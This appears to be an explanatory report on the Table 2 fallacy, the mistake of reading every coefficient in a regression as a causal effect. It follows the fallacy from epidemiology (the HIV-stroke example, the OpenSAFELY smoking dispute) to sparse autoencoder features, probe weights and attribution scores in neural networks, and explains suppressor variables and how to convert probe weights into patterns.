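# When sparse features, probe weights and attribution scores in neural networks are mistaken for causes

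## What is the Table 2 fallacy?

The Table 2 fallacy is the mistake of reading every estimate from a statistical model as the same kind of causal effect, when the researcher chose the variables to estimate only one effect. For example, a researcher who wants to know how an infection affects an outcome puts other variables into the model to make the comparison fair. The software then returns an estimate for every variable, not just the infection. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake after the usual layout of a medical paper, where Table 1 describes the people in the study and Table 2 lists the estimates.

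Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, behave according to a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Researchers try to explain a network by scoring its inputs or internal parts, and here too it is easy to mistake a high score for a cause. In this report, a cause is a variable that would change the outcome if someone set it to another value. A proxy predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with a cause, and setting it to another value would not change the outcome. Epidemiologists have worked out in some detail how readers of a table of coefficients come to confuse the two, so this section starts with their account.

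### Regression and adjusted coefficients

A regression is an equation that predicts an outcome from other variables. A linear regression has the form Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error, and is usually fitted by least squares, which chooses the b's that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A regression with several predictors is called multivariable, and each predictor's b is called an adjusted coefficient. It is the average difference in Y between people who differ by one unit on that variable and match on every other variable in the equation. Suppose coffee drinkers have more heart attacks than other people, but only because more of them smoke. In a regression on coffee alone, coffee has a positive coefficient. Adding smoking to the equation means comparing coffee drinkers with non-drinkers who smoke equally, and the coefficient for coffee falls to about zero.

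Medical outcomes are often yes-or-no events, for which logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds (the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event). Some studies instead report risk ratios, which divide one group's risk by another's, or hazard ratios, which do the same with the rate of events over time. For both ratios, 1 means no difference between the groups.

*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of teaching notes from DAGitty, a program for drawing causal diagrams, traces the whole problem to a mismatch between the researcher's thinking and the regression. The researcher thinks in terms of one exposure and several adjustment variables, but the regression equation has only an outcome and a list of predictors, with nothing to mark which predictor is the exposure.

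### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows the assumptions about cause and effect that the equation leaves out. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another stands for the assumption that the first causes the second. A missing arrow stands for the assumption that there is no direct effect. The arrows cannot form a loop. The diagram depicts the process that produced the data, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains, so it can include variables that nobody measured.

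A variable that causes two others is a confounder of the relation between them. Smoking is the confounder in the coffee example, and adjusting for it removes a false association. A mediator lies on the causal path between two variables. If smoking damages arteries and damaged arteries lead to strokes, arterial damage is a mediator, and comparing smokers with non-smokers whose arteries are equally damaged leaves out part of smoking's effect on strokes.

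A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates an association between them where there was none. Suppose a college admits applicants for either good grades or sporting talent, which are unrelated among the applicants. The two will be negatively related among the students it admits, because a student who got in with poor grades is probably good at sport.

A variable's total effect on an outcome runs through all the causal paths from the variable to the outcome. A direct effect is the part that remains when the analyst holds specified intermediate variables (mediators) fixed, so a variable has a separate direct effect for each set of mediators the analyst could hold fixed.

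The data alone usually don't show which role a variable plays. Adjusting for a confounder removes bias, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect, yet both can shrink an association by exactly the same amount. *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* therefore defines the roles by position in the diagram rather than by statistical behaviour.

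### HIV, smoking, age and stroke

Westreich and Greenland's main example is an imaginary study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over the next ten years. In their diagram, age and smoking both make infection more likely and directly affect stroke, so they confound the effect of HIV. Age also affects smoking. To adjust for both confounders, the researcher fits one logistic regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age, and reports the three coefficients.

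If the diagram is right, the HIV coefficient is a total effect, because no variable in the model lies between HIV and stroke, and adjusting for smoking and age removes the confounding. Smoking affects stroke partly through HIV, but the model includes HIV, so the smoking coefficient is only the direct effect of smoking with HIV held fixed. The age coefficient leaves out even more, since it is the effect of ageing with both HIV and smoking held fixed. (Westreich and Greenland are wary of talking about effects of age at all, because nobody can set a person's age.) All three coefficients are valid causal effects at this stage, but a reader who ranks the variables by the size of their coefficients is comparing one total effect with two direct effects.

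Then they add an unmeasured variable U that affects both smoking and stroke, such as a trait or circumstance that leads people to smoke and also harms them in other ways. U does not bias the HIV coefficient, because it is connected to HIV only through smoking, and the model already adjusts for smoking. Adjusting for smoking does open another route, which runs from HIV back to age, forward to smoking, back to U and on to stroke. It opens because smoking is a collider on that route, but adjusting for age closes it.

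U biases the other two coefficients. It confounds smoking and stroke, so the smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. Age and U are unrelated in the population, but both cause smoking, so they become related among people who smoke the same amount, much as grades and sport did among the admitted students. The age coefficient therefore includes some of the effect of U. The researcher cannot avoid this by dropping smoking from the model, because the HIV estimate requires adjusting for it.

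Product terms, which let the effect of one variable vary with another, have the same problem. Suppose the researcher finds that HIV raises the odds of stroke more in smokers than in non-smokers. That difference can be real without being caused by smoking, because the unmeasured U may be more common among smokers and may be what makes HIV more dangerous. Persuading people to quit smoking would then not change the effect of HIV.

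### The same example with numbers

An invented linear version makes the size of these errors visible. Let A stand for age, S for smoking, H for HIV and Y for stroke risk, each treated as a continuous score for simplicity. A and U are independent, each with variance 1, and every noise term is independent of everything else:

S = 0.6A + 0.6U + noise (variance 0.28)

H = 0.5S + 0.3A + noise

Y = 0.4H + 0.3S + 0.2A + 0.5U + noise

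The last line gives the direct effects on Y, which are 0.4 for HIV, 0.3 for smoking and 0.2 for age. Multiplying the coefficients along each causal path to Y and adding the products gives a variable's total effect. HIV has a single path, so its total effect is also 0.4. Smoking acts directly and through HIV, so its total effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Age acts directly (0.2), through HIV (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12) and through smoking (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, using the total effect of smoking), so its total effect is 0.62.

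Now regress Y on H, S and A, with U missing from the data. Least squares in effect replaces U with the best linear guess at U from the three variables it has. H adds nothing to that guess, because H depends only on S, A and unrelated noise. What remains informative is the part of smoking that age does not account for, S − 0.6A, which equals 0.6U plus noise. Its variance is 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64 and its covariance with U is 0.6, so the best guess is

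U ≈ (0.6 / 0.64)(S − 0.6A) = 0.9375S − 0.5625A.

U has a coefficient of 0.5 in the equation for Y, so half of the guess at U, about 0.47S − 0.28A, is added to the direct effects. The coefficient for smoking becomes 0.3 + 0.47 = 0.77, the one for age becomes 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08, and the one for HIV stays at 0.40.

| Variable | Coefficient in the single regression | True direct effect | True total effect |
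|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Smoking | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Age | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The regression gives age a small negative coefficient, even though age has the largest total effect of the three and raises stroke risk along every path. Suppose two people smoke the same amount and one is a unit older. Age alone would lead the older one to smoke more. Since they smoke equally, the older one probably has less of U, by 0.5625 on average. That lowers the expected stroke risk by 0.28, which more than cancels the 0.2 that age adds.

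A larger sample would not help, because the estimates converge to these values as the data grow. Checking predictive accuracy would not help either, because −0.08 is the best coefficient for predicting Y from these three variables. An analyst who "corrected" it to 0.2 would predict Y less accurately.

### A real case: preterm birth in California

In *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) studied how much the fallacy matters in real data, using 2,963,888 single births in California between 2007 and 2012. Their main exposure was preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy involving high blood pressure, and their outcome was preterm birth. They fitted one model with preeclampsia, previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education, along with her age, race, weight and smoking. Then they fitted a separate model for each secondary variable.

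In Bandoli and colleagues' joint model, preeclampsia had a risk ratio of 4.65, which is a total effect under their diagram. The risk ratio for previous preterm birth was 3.56, which is a direct effect because an earlier preterm birth may also act through preeclampsia. Removing preeclampsia from the model raised that figure to 3.91 but barely changed the risk ratio for education, from 1.12 to 1.13. They had assumed that education has no effect on preeclampsia, so its coefficient was already a total effect in the joint model. A table can therefore contain more than one total effect if the diagram allows it.

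The risk ratio for alcohol abuse changed the most. It was 1.49 in the joint model and 1.61 with preeclampsia removed, but neither model included drug abuse, which is associated with alcohol abuse and has its own effect on preterm birth. Adding drug abuse lowered the ratio to 1.15. Bandoli and colleagues describe the change from 1.49 to 1.15 as a fall of 23%, which understates it, because the extra risk that a reader would have attributed to alcohol fell from 49% to 15%.

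These figures depend on the diagram being right, and Bandoli and colleagues say theirs is a teaching device. It assumes, for example, that drug abuse affects preeclampsia only through alcohol abuse, which they call perhaps unlikely. Still, the figures show that the two errors in the HIV example can differ a lot in size. Mistaking a direct effect for a total effect produced an error of about 10% here, while the missing confounder accounted for most of an apparent effect.

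*A scoping review of Table 2 fallacy in the oral health literature* (Akinkugbe, Simon and Brody, 2021) found the fallacy in 189 of 421 eligible articles from four journals, or 45%. The review defined the fallacy as reporting the main exposure and the adjustment variables from one model in the same table, so the count includes articles that don't misinterpret the results themselves but present them in a way that could lead readers to do so.

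### The dispute over OpenSAFELY

The best-known dispute over the Table 2 fallacy came early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) linked the health records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths related to COVID-19 and reported hazard ratios for many characteristics. Current smokers had a higher death rate than people who had never smoked when the model adjusted only for age and sex (hazard ratio 1.14), but a lower one when it included all the covariates (0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97).

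Williamson and colleagues investigated the reversal themselves. Adding chronic respiratory disease to age, sex and smoking was enough to lower the ratio to 0.98. Smoking causes chronic respiratory disease, so the disease is probably a mediator, and they wrote that the fully adjusted ratio therefore has no causal interpretation. Adjusting only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity gave a ratio of 1.07 (interval 0.98 to 1.18).

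An earlier draft, released in May 2020, was less carefully worded and mentioned "a slight protective effect" in current smokers. In *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) pointed to this phrase and to people on Twitter who were already saying that smoking protects. They called reading the hazard ratios as causal "a classic Table 2 Fallacy". They also asked what the ratios were for if they were not causal, since a single ratio taken from a large model is not a prediction tool either.

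The final paper, published in July, included an explicit caution against causal readings. In its *Peer Review File*, a referee asked whether some of the models were overadjusted. Williamson and colleagues answered that they were describing associations and that a causal analysis of each variable would need its own paper. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021) still charged them with a Table 2 fallacy in the subtitle of *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*. One expert, in a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, doubted that the results could be informative without a causal interpretation.

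In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, Williamson and colleagues replied that they "had never set out to estimate causal effects". They agreed that readers should avoid causal interpretations, and noted that they had dropped the ambiguous phrase "risk factors" after early feedback. They argued that studies can be descriptive, as well as causal or predictive. With a new disease, knowing who is dying helps with planning and with deciding which causal questions to study first.

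Both sides agreed that 0.89 is not the effect of smoking, but disagreed about whether it is worth printing as a description. The descriptive defence seems sound for much of the table. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) criticise this type of study severely in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, but give early COVID-19 research as a case where it was useful. The defence is weaker for the smoking figure. As a description, 0.89 compares smokers with people who never smoked but have equally bad lungs, hearts and so on, and few readers want to know about that group. The plainer figure of 1.14 describes smokers better.

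### What epidemiologists recommend

Westreich and Greenland would start with a causal diagram based on what is already known about the subject. The simplest remedy is then to report only the estimate for the main exposure and mention the adjustment variables in a footnote. A researcher who wants to estimate several effects should fit a separate model for each exposure. In their example, the model for HIV adjusts for smoking and age, the model for smoking adjusts for age but not HIV, and the model for age includes only age. Any direct effect that stays in the table should be labeled as such, and its model has to include the variables that confound it, even those not needed to estimate the main exposure's effect.

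In the linear example, regressing Y on age alone returns 0.62, the correct total effect. Regressing Y on smoking and age returns 0.97 for smoking, which is further from the true total effect of 0.5 than the 0.77 in the original table. Leaving out HIV restored the path through HIV but did not adjust for U. Only a regression that also includes U gives 0.5. Fitting one model per exposure avoids confusing direct and total effects, but it can't correct for a missing common cause unless someone measures that cause.

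Researchers disagree about whether to report the leftover coefficients. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a 2025 primer for stroke researchers, says they have no substantive meaning for the causal effect and are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland mention a reason to keep some of them. A later study of HIV and stroke that lacks data on smoking would need the direct effect of smoking to work out how biased its own result might be. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo would allow the full table if the text uses "associated with" and avoids "protective factor". They add that no coefficient can be read as causal until the researcher has stated the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question) and the assumptions that connect the coefficient to the estimand. Using separate models also raises the risk of a false positive,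 because each model adds a test. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

### Three kinds of number from neural networks

For a given input, each unit in a neural network has a value, called its activation. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild that vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In symbols, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the activation vector, b is a constant, the d's are fixed directions and nearly all of the f's are zero on any one input. A dictionary feature is one direction d together with its activation strength f on each input. Researchers commonly name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strong, so one active mostly on contracts and statutes might be labelled "legal language".

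A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. Its weights are adjusted coefficients in the sense above, but there may be thousands of them, and researchers usually haven't chosen one as the exposure.

An attribution score assigns part of a model's output to an input or an internal component. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examine a popular family of these scores, computed by treating the inputs as players in a cooperative game and dividing the output among them. Each input's share, called its Shapley value, is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could join the game. Kumar and colleagues find mathematical problems with using Shapley values this way,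 and argue that fixing them introduces further complications, including a need for causal reasoning.

*$\phi$-Table* (2025) uses SHAP, a widely used method of this family, to produce a table very similar to a medical Table 2. It fits a regression on the inputs that SHAP ranks highest and reports coefficients with confidence intervals and p-values. However, the outcome in that regression is the trained model's prediction, and the paper warns that the coefficients "do not estimate causal effects" on the real outcome.

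## Which causal question is each of these numbers supposed to answer?

The imaginary HIV study had one outcome, stroke, so it was clear what effect a proposed cause was supposed to have. With a neural network, the outcome could be either the real-world event the network predicts or the prediction itself, and a variable can cause one without causing the other.

### The letterhead example

Suppose we train a network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from patient notes written at two hospitals. Hospital A serves a retirement town, and hospital B serves a student town. Age raises the risk of pneumonia, so 40% of A's notes are about patients with the disease, compared with 10% of B's. Every note carries its hospital's letterhead. The network learns to give a higher probability to notes with A's letterhead because this reduces its training error.

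Printing A's letterhead on B's notes raises the network's output, but it makes nobody in the student town ill. The letterhead is therefore a real cause when the question is about the model, that is, what causes the network to give its output. The question about the data is what causes the outcome, here pneumonia, in the world that produced the data, and for that question the letterhead is only a proxy. An explanation that ranks the letterhead first correctly describes the model, but it would be wrong as an account of what causes pneumonia.

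*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case with chest X-rays. The images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time.

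That evidence is circumstantial, but Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. A tenfold difference in prevalence between the sources improved performance on new images from those sources, but not on images from Indiana. This was an intervention on the training data, so it is fairly good evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

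Clinical text has the same problem. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses notes from two sources. Drug abuse is documented in 41.1% of the notes from one source and 19.8% of the notes from the other. The gap probably comes from how each site's notes were sampled. A classifier that recognises the source would then be relying on how the dataset was assembled, which may have no bearing on drug abuse anywhere else.

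*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes how a clinician could confuse the two questions. An explanation tool shows that low blood pressure contributed most to a sepsis warning, and the clinician concludes that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the tool only explained the warning. The mistake is easier to spot in CHAI's other example, where a network correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous based on the patient's eyeball.

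### Causes with low scores

A high score for a non-cause is only one way for the two answers to differ. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the effect of a variable X on an outcome Y as

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)],

where E is an average and do(X = +1) means setting X to one standard deviation above its mean, whatever it would otherwise have been. They generated data from five small causal diagrams and compared this effect with the scores from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. Variables that the outcome itself had caused received high scores, although changing them would leave the outcome as it was. A variable that acted on the outcome only through a mediator received a low score, although changing it would have a large effect. The model already had the mediator as an input and gained little from the variable behind it, much as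 age lost its coefficient once smoking and HIV were in the regression. All these scores could be accurate descriptions of the model.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the scores should be true to the bank's model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs scores that are true to the data, whichever model was fitted to it. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found more of the 40 with scores that spread credit over correlated genes than with scores limited to the genes the fitted model used. But these scores are "true to the data" only in the sense that they reflect its correlations. They give the biologist a better shortlist for experiments,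 but they can't distinguish a causal gene from one closely correlated with it.

Making the model easier to inspect does not answer the question about the data either. Tennant's 2020 talk, *Table 2 Fallacy*, uses the reported link between baldness and severe COVID-19 as an example. Older people and men are more likely both to be bald and to die of the disease, so the apparent importance of baldness depends on whether the model includes age and sex. A reader can see every coefficient in a plain additive equation and still need a causal model of how the data arose to know what the coefficient for baldness means. Tennant concludes that data-driven predictive models cannot be interpreted, "however transparent". That is right for the question about the data but too strong for the question about the model. If the equation adds 0.3 to a bald patient's score, baldness raises the score by 0.3, regardless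 of how the data arose.

### What the three numbers estimate

*Null importance* (2026) calls feature importance "a family of questions", and different numbers computed from neural networks correspond to different questions in that family. The way software computes each number determines its estimand, whether or not the person using it has chosen one.

A dictionary feature's activation is a coordinate. A common type of sparse autoencoder is trained to minimize

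‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of the activation vector x and λ sets the price of using features. The activation f₁ is therefore the amount of direction d₁ that helps to rebuild x cheaply. Neither term refers to pneumonia or to the network's output. Yet when researchers label a feature "pneumonia", they usually go on to claim that the network has a concept of pneumonia and that this feature is how the concept affects the output.

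A probe weight is a coefficient, adjusted for the other activations, for predicting a label that the researcher supplied. A successful probe shows that a linear rule can recover the label from the activations. The probe would work just as well if the information were only a by-product, so its success doesn't establish the usual claim that the network represents the concept and computes with it. A single weight is even weaker evidence, since it can be large on an activation that carries no information about the concept.

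An attribution score is a share of one output relative to a baseline. Chen and colleagues give a simple formula for the Shapley value of an input to a linear model, when the score is meant to be true to the model: the input's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the pneumonia classifier is

output = 0.05 + 0.20L + 0.60S,

where L is 1 for A's letterhead and S is 1 if the note mentions a shadow on the lung. If half of the baseline notes come from A, the letterhead's share of the output for one of A's notes is 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. If all the baseline notes come from A, the share is 0.20 × (1 − 1) = 0. The classifier and the note are the same in both calculations.

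People usually claim that the input was responsible for the output, or even for the disease. In this linear model, the 0.10 does have a causal meaning for the output, because it is the average drop in the output when the letterhead is replaced with that of a random baseline note. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods have no such meaning without assumptions that their users rarely state.

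Attribution scores can still suggest what to test when the question is about the model. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to find words about discharge that a classifier was treating as evidence that the patient would soon leave hospital. They masked those words in the training notes and retrained the classifier. In a preliminary evaluation, its new predictions were more cautious and better calibrated, though not always better at separating the patients who left from those who stayed.

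### Three levels of evidence

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match each claim about a network's internals to the evidence behind it. It uses a ranking by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association, the lowest level, concerns which variables tend to occur together. Intervention concerns what happens on average when someone sets a variable. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one past case if a variable had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next level up.

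Their main example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activations at one layer.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing h change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new kinds of prompt |
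| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model's refusal, what change to h would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

h is associated with refusal if p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), and intervening on h affects refusal if p(refusal | do(h)) differs from p(refusal). p(refusal | h) and p(refusal | do(h)) can differ because an earlier layer may affect both h and refusal, just as smoking affected both coffee drinking and heart attacks.

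Finding that a feature activates on a concept is evidence at the lowest level. The researcher runs the network on many inputs and finds that the ones that activate the feature strongly have something in common. But the input is a common cause of the feature's activation and the network's output, so the two may be correlated even if the feature doesn't affect the output. The autoencoder computes the feature's activation from a copy of the network's activations, and the network doesn't use the result to produce its output. To reach the next level, the researcher has to change the network's own activations along the feature's direction and rerun the remaining layers.

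In the X-ray data, a feature can look like a pneumonia detector merely because it is associated with pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images in the two main collections. A feature that recognised only Mount Sinai would be active on 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others. Someone browsing its activations might well label it "pneumonia", and the label would predict fairly well where else the feature was active.

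Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers, 99 of 185 claims (53.5%) used wording from a higher level than the method. This figure depends heavily on how the claims were coded. Language models annotated them, with limited human checking, and treated hedged claims as unhedged. They also counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover something. Treating some conventional phrases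 as harmless lowered the figure to 47%. The study is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of its claims are wrong.

### Identifiability

Even at the right level, the evidence may fit several answers. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. Joshi and colleagues also apply this idea to explanations, grouping those that the evidence cannot distinguish. For example, intervening on one group of neurons may change the output, but intervening on another group might have worked equally well. The experiment then supports the claim that the first group is sufficient, but doesn't establish whether it is the mechanism.

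Different feature dictionaries can reconstruct the same vector exactly. For example, (3, 1) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1), but it is also 2 times (1, 1) plus 1 times (1, −1). The coordinates mean different things in each case. Penalizing active features rules out many such alternatives, but several sparse dictionaries may still score about equally well, and a low training loss does not show that any of them matches the concepts a person has in mind.

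Non-uniqueness also shows up in networks small enough to search completely. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits (sets of connected components) that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several possible interpretations of each circuit. The paper's own results suggest that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. It found that alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The degree of non-uniqueness therefore seems to vary, and researchers can measure it.

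### Where the comparison with epidemiology breaks down

The central problem in the Table 2 fallacy also affects all three kinds of number, because a long list of them doesn't show which ones have a causal meaning. Otherwise, someone studying a network is much better off than an epidemiologist. Nobody can give people HIV to see who has a stroke, but a researcher can set any activation in a network to any value and run the same input again. There is also no equivalent of the unmeasured U, because the researcher can record every quantity between input and output.

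In *Position*, Karimi (2026) calls this kind of research "successful, exact causal discovery" on the network's computation. He treats a deterministic network as already a complete causal model, with its layers as the variables and the input as the background conditions. Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. Karimi's view seems better for raw activations, since rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed gives exactly the output that would have occurred. The pessimism is justified for concepts, because a researcher who wants to find out what a model would have done if it had not classed a request as harmful has to know which change to the activations amounts to that. Karimi accepts that billions of low-level variables are no use to a human reader until someone groups them into larger ones.

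This access doesn't help answer the question about the data. A complete account of how the letterhead changes the pneumonia classifier's output contains no information about what makes people ill. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world that must be tested with other evidence.

Epidemiologists have the advantage with the larger units. HIV infection and smoking exist independently of any statistical analysis. Some epidemiological variables are more artificial, such as body mass index, which diet, exercise or illness can lower with different consequences for health. But even body mass index has a fixed definition, so a second study can measure the same thing. A dictionary feature is a product of the training objective and may not correspond to anything the network computes. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features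 can change between training runs of an autoencoder, even when the features together cover the same part of the activation space.

This makes it harder to interpret an intervention on a feature. Suppose a dictionary for the pneumonia classifier contains a direction that mixes A's letterhead with signs that the patient is elderly, because the two usually occur together. Removing that direction lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia. This shows that something along the direction affects the output, but not whether it is the letterhead, which has no effect on the disease, or the patient's age, which does.

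## Why can a probe put weight on a unit that carries no information about the concept?

A linear probe combines many units, so it can put weight on a unit that carries no information about the concept if that unit helps cancel noise in another. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. The standard account comes from brain imaging, but the same algebra applies to probes. Brain imaging researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, or channels, and want to know which channels picked up the mental process they are studying. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used small examples to show that the classifier's weights don't identify those channels.

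### Suppression

In the simplest example, one channel records the signal s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). They are equally large, although x₂ contains none of the signal. (A Shapley value computed from these weights would give x₂ credit too.)

In a causal diagram, the signal s and the distractor d both cause x₁, so x₁ is a collider. The probe's weight on x₂ is a coefficient adjusted for x₁, and holding x₁ fixed makes the distractor and the signal associated, much as holding smoking fixed made age and U associated in the stroke example.

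A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the weight on the unit with the signal. In Haufe and colleagues' next example there are two classes. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is 0 in both. Within each class the covariance matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, is

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The negative entries mean that when noise pushes x₁ up, x₂ tends to be low. If both classes are normally distributed with this covariance, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means, here (3, 0). This method is called linear discriminant analysis. The resulting weights are proportional to (1, 2), which is easy to check by multiplying them by Σ:

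1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The result, (0.42, 0), points in the same direction as (3, 0), so the weights are correct. Channel x₂ has no information about the class, yet it gets twice the weight of x₁, which has all of it. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ keeps the class means 3 apart but cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

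### Converting weights into patterns

The weights describe how to combine the channels to estimate the signal. A researcher who wants to locate the signal needs to know how strongly it appears in each channel. Haufe and colleagues call this the activation pattern and derive it from the weights.

Let ŝ = wᵀx be the probe's estimate (the weighted sum of the channels), with every variable centred on zero. Write the channels as x = aŝ + ε, where a is the pattern and ε is the part of the channels that is uncorrelated with the estimate. Multiply both sides by ŝ and take the average. The ε term vanishes, which leaves E[xŝ] = a × var(ŝ). Because ŝ = wᵀx, the left side equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels over the whole dataset. Therefore

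a = Σₓw / var(ŝ).

For several estimates, the weight vectors become the columns of a matrix W and the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹, where Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the estimates. When there is only one estimate, each entry of the pattern is the coefficient from regressing one channel on that estimate.

In the heartbeat example, if s and d are independent, x₂ has zero covariance with x₁ − x₂ = s, so the pattern is (1, 0). In the two-class example with equal classes, Σₓ also includes the spread between the class means, which adds 2.25 to its first entry. Multiplying Σₓ by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), and dividing by the variance of the estimate, also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0) again.

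For a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to each unit's own covariance with the label, which a researcher could compute without training a probe. With two classes, it is proportional to Δμ, the difference between the class means. Converting weights to a pattern therefore replaces adjusted coefficients with unadjusted ones, which removes suppressors but also discards the probe's adjustment for the other units.

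A large entry in the pattern means only that the unit is correlated with the probe's estimate. A pattern for pneumonia, for example, would include any units that respond to hospital A's letterhead. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot separate correlated processes. They also warn that noise left in the estimate shows up in the pattern.

### The simulation, and whether regularisation helps

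Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from an 8-by-8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They trained logistic regressions to predict the class and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal.

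| What they compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights without regularisation | 0.44 |
| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with an L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns converted from any of these weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across the datasets that a significance test would have found them significant. That result would have correctly indicated that the weights helped the classifier, but it would have been no use for locating the signal.

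Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the fitting objective. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many of them to zero, while an L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares and shrinks them all. Haufe and colleagues argue that this penalises the wrong quantity. If a researcher believes that a signal appears in only a few units, the pattern should be sparse, but sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern. A probe can decode a signal from a single unit even when every unit carries it. In the heartbeat example, only one unit carries the signal, but the probe needs two nonzero weights to decode it. Haufe and colleagues still recommend regularisation when data are scarce, because it improves the estimate, but the researcher should then convert the weights into a pattern or penalise the pattern itself.

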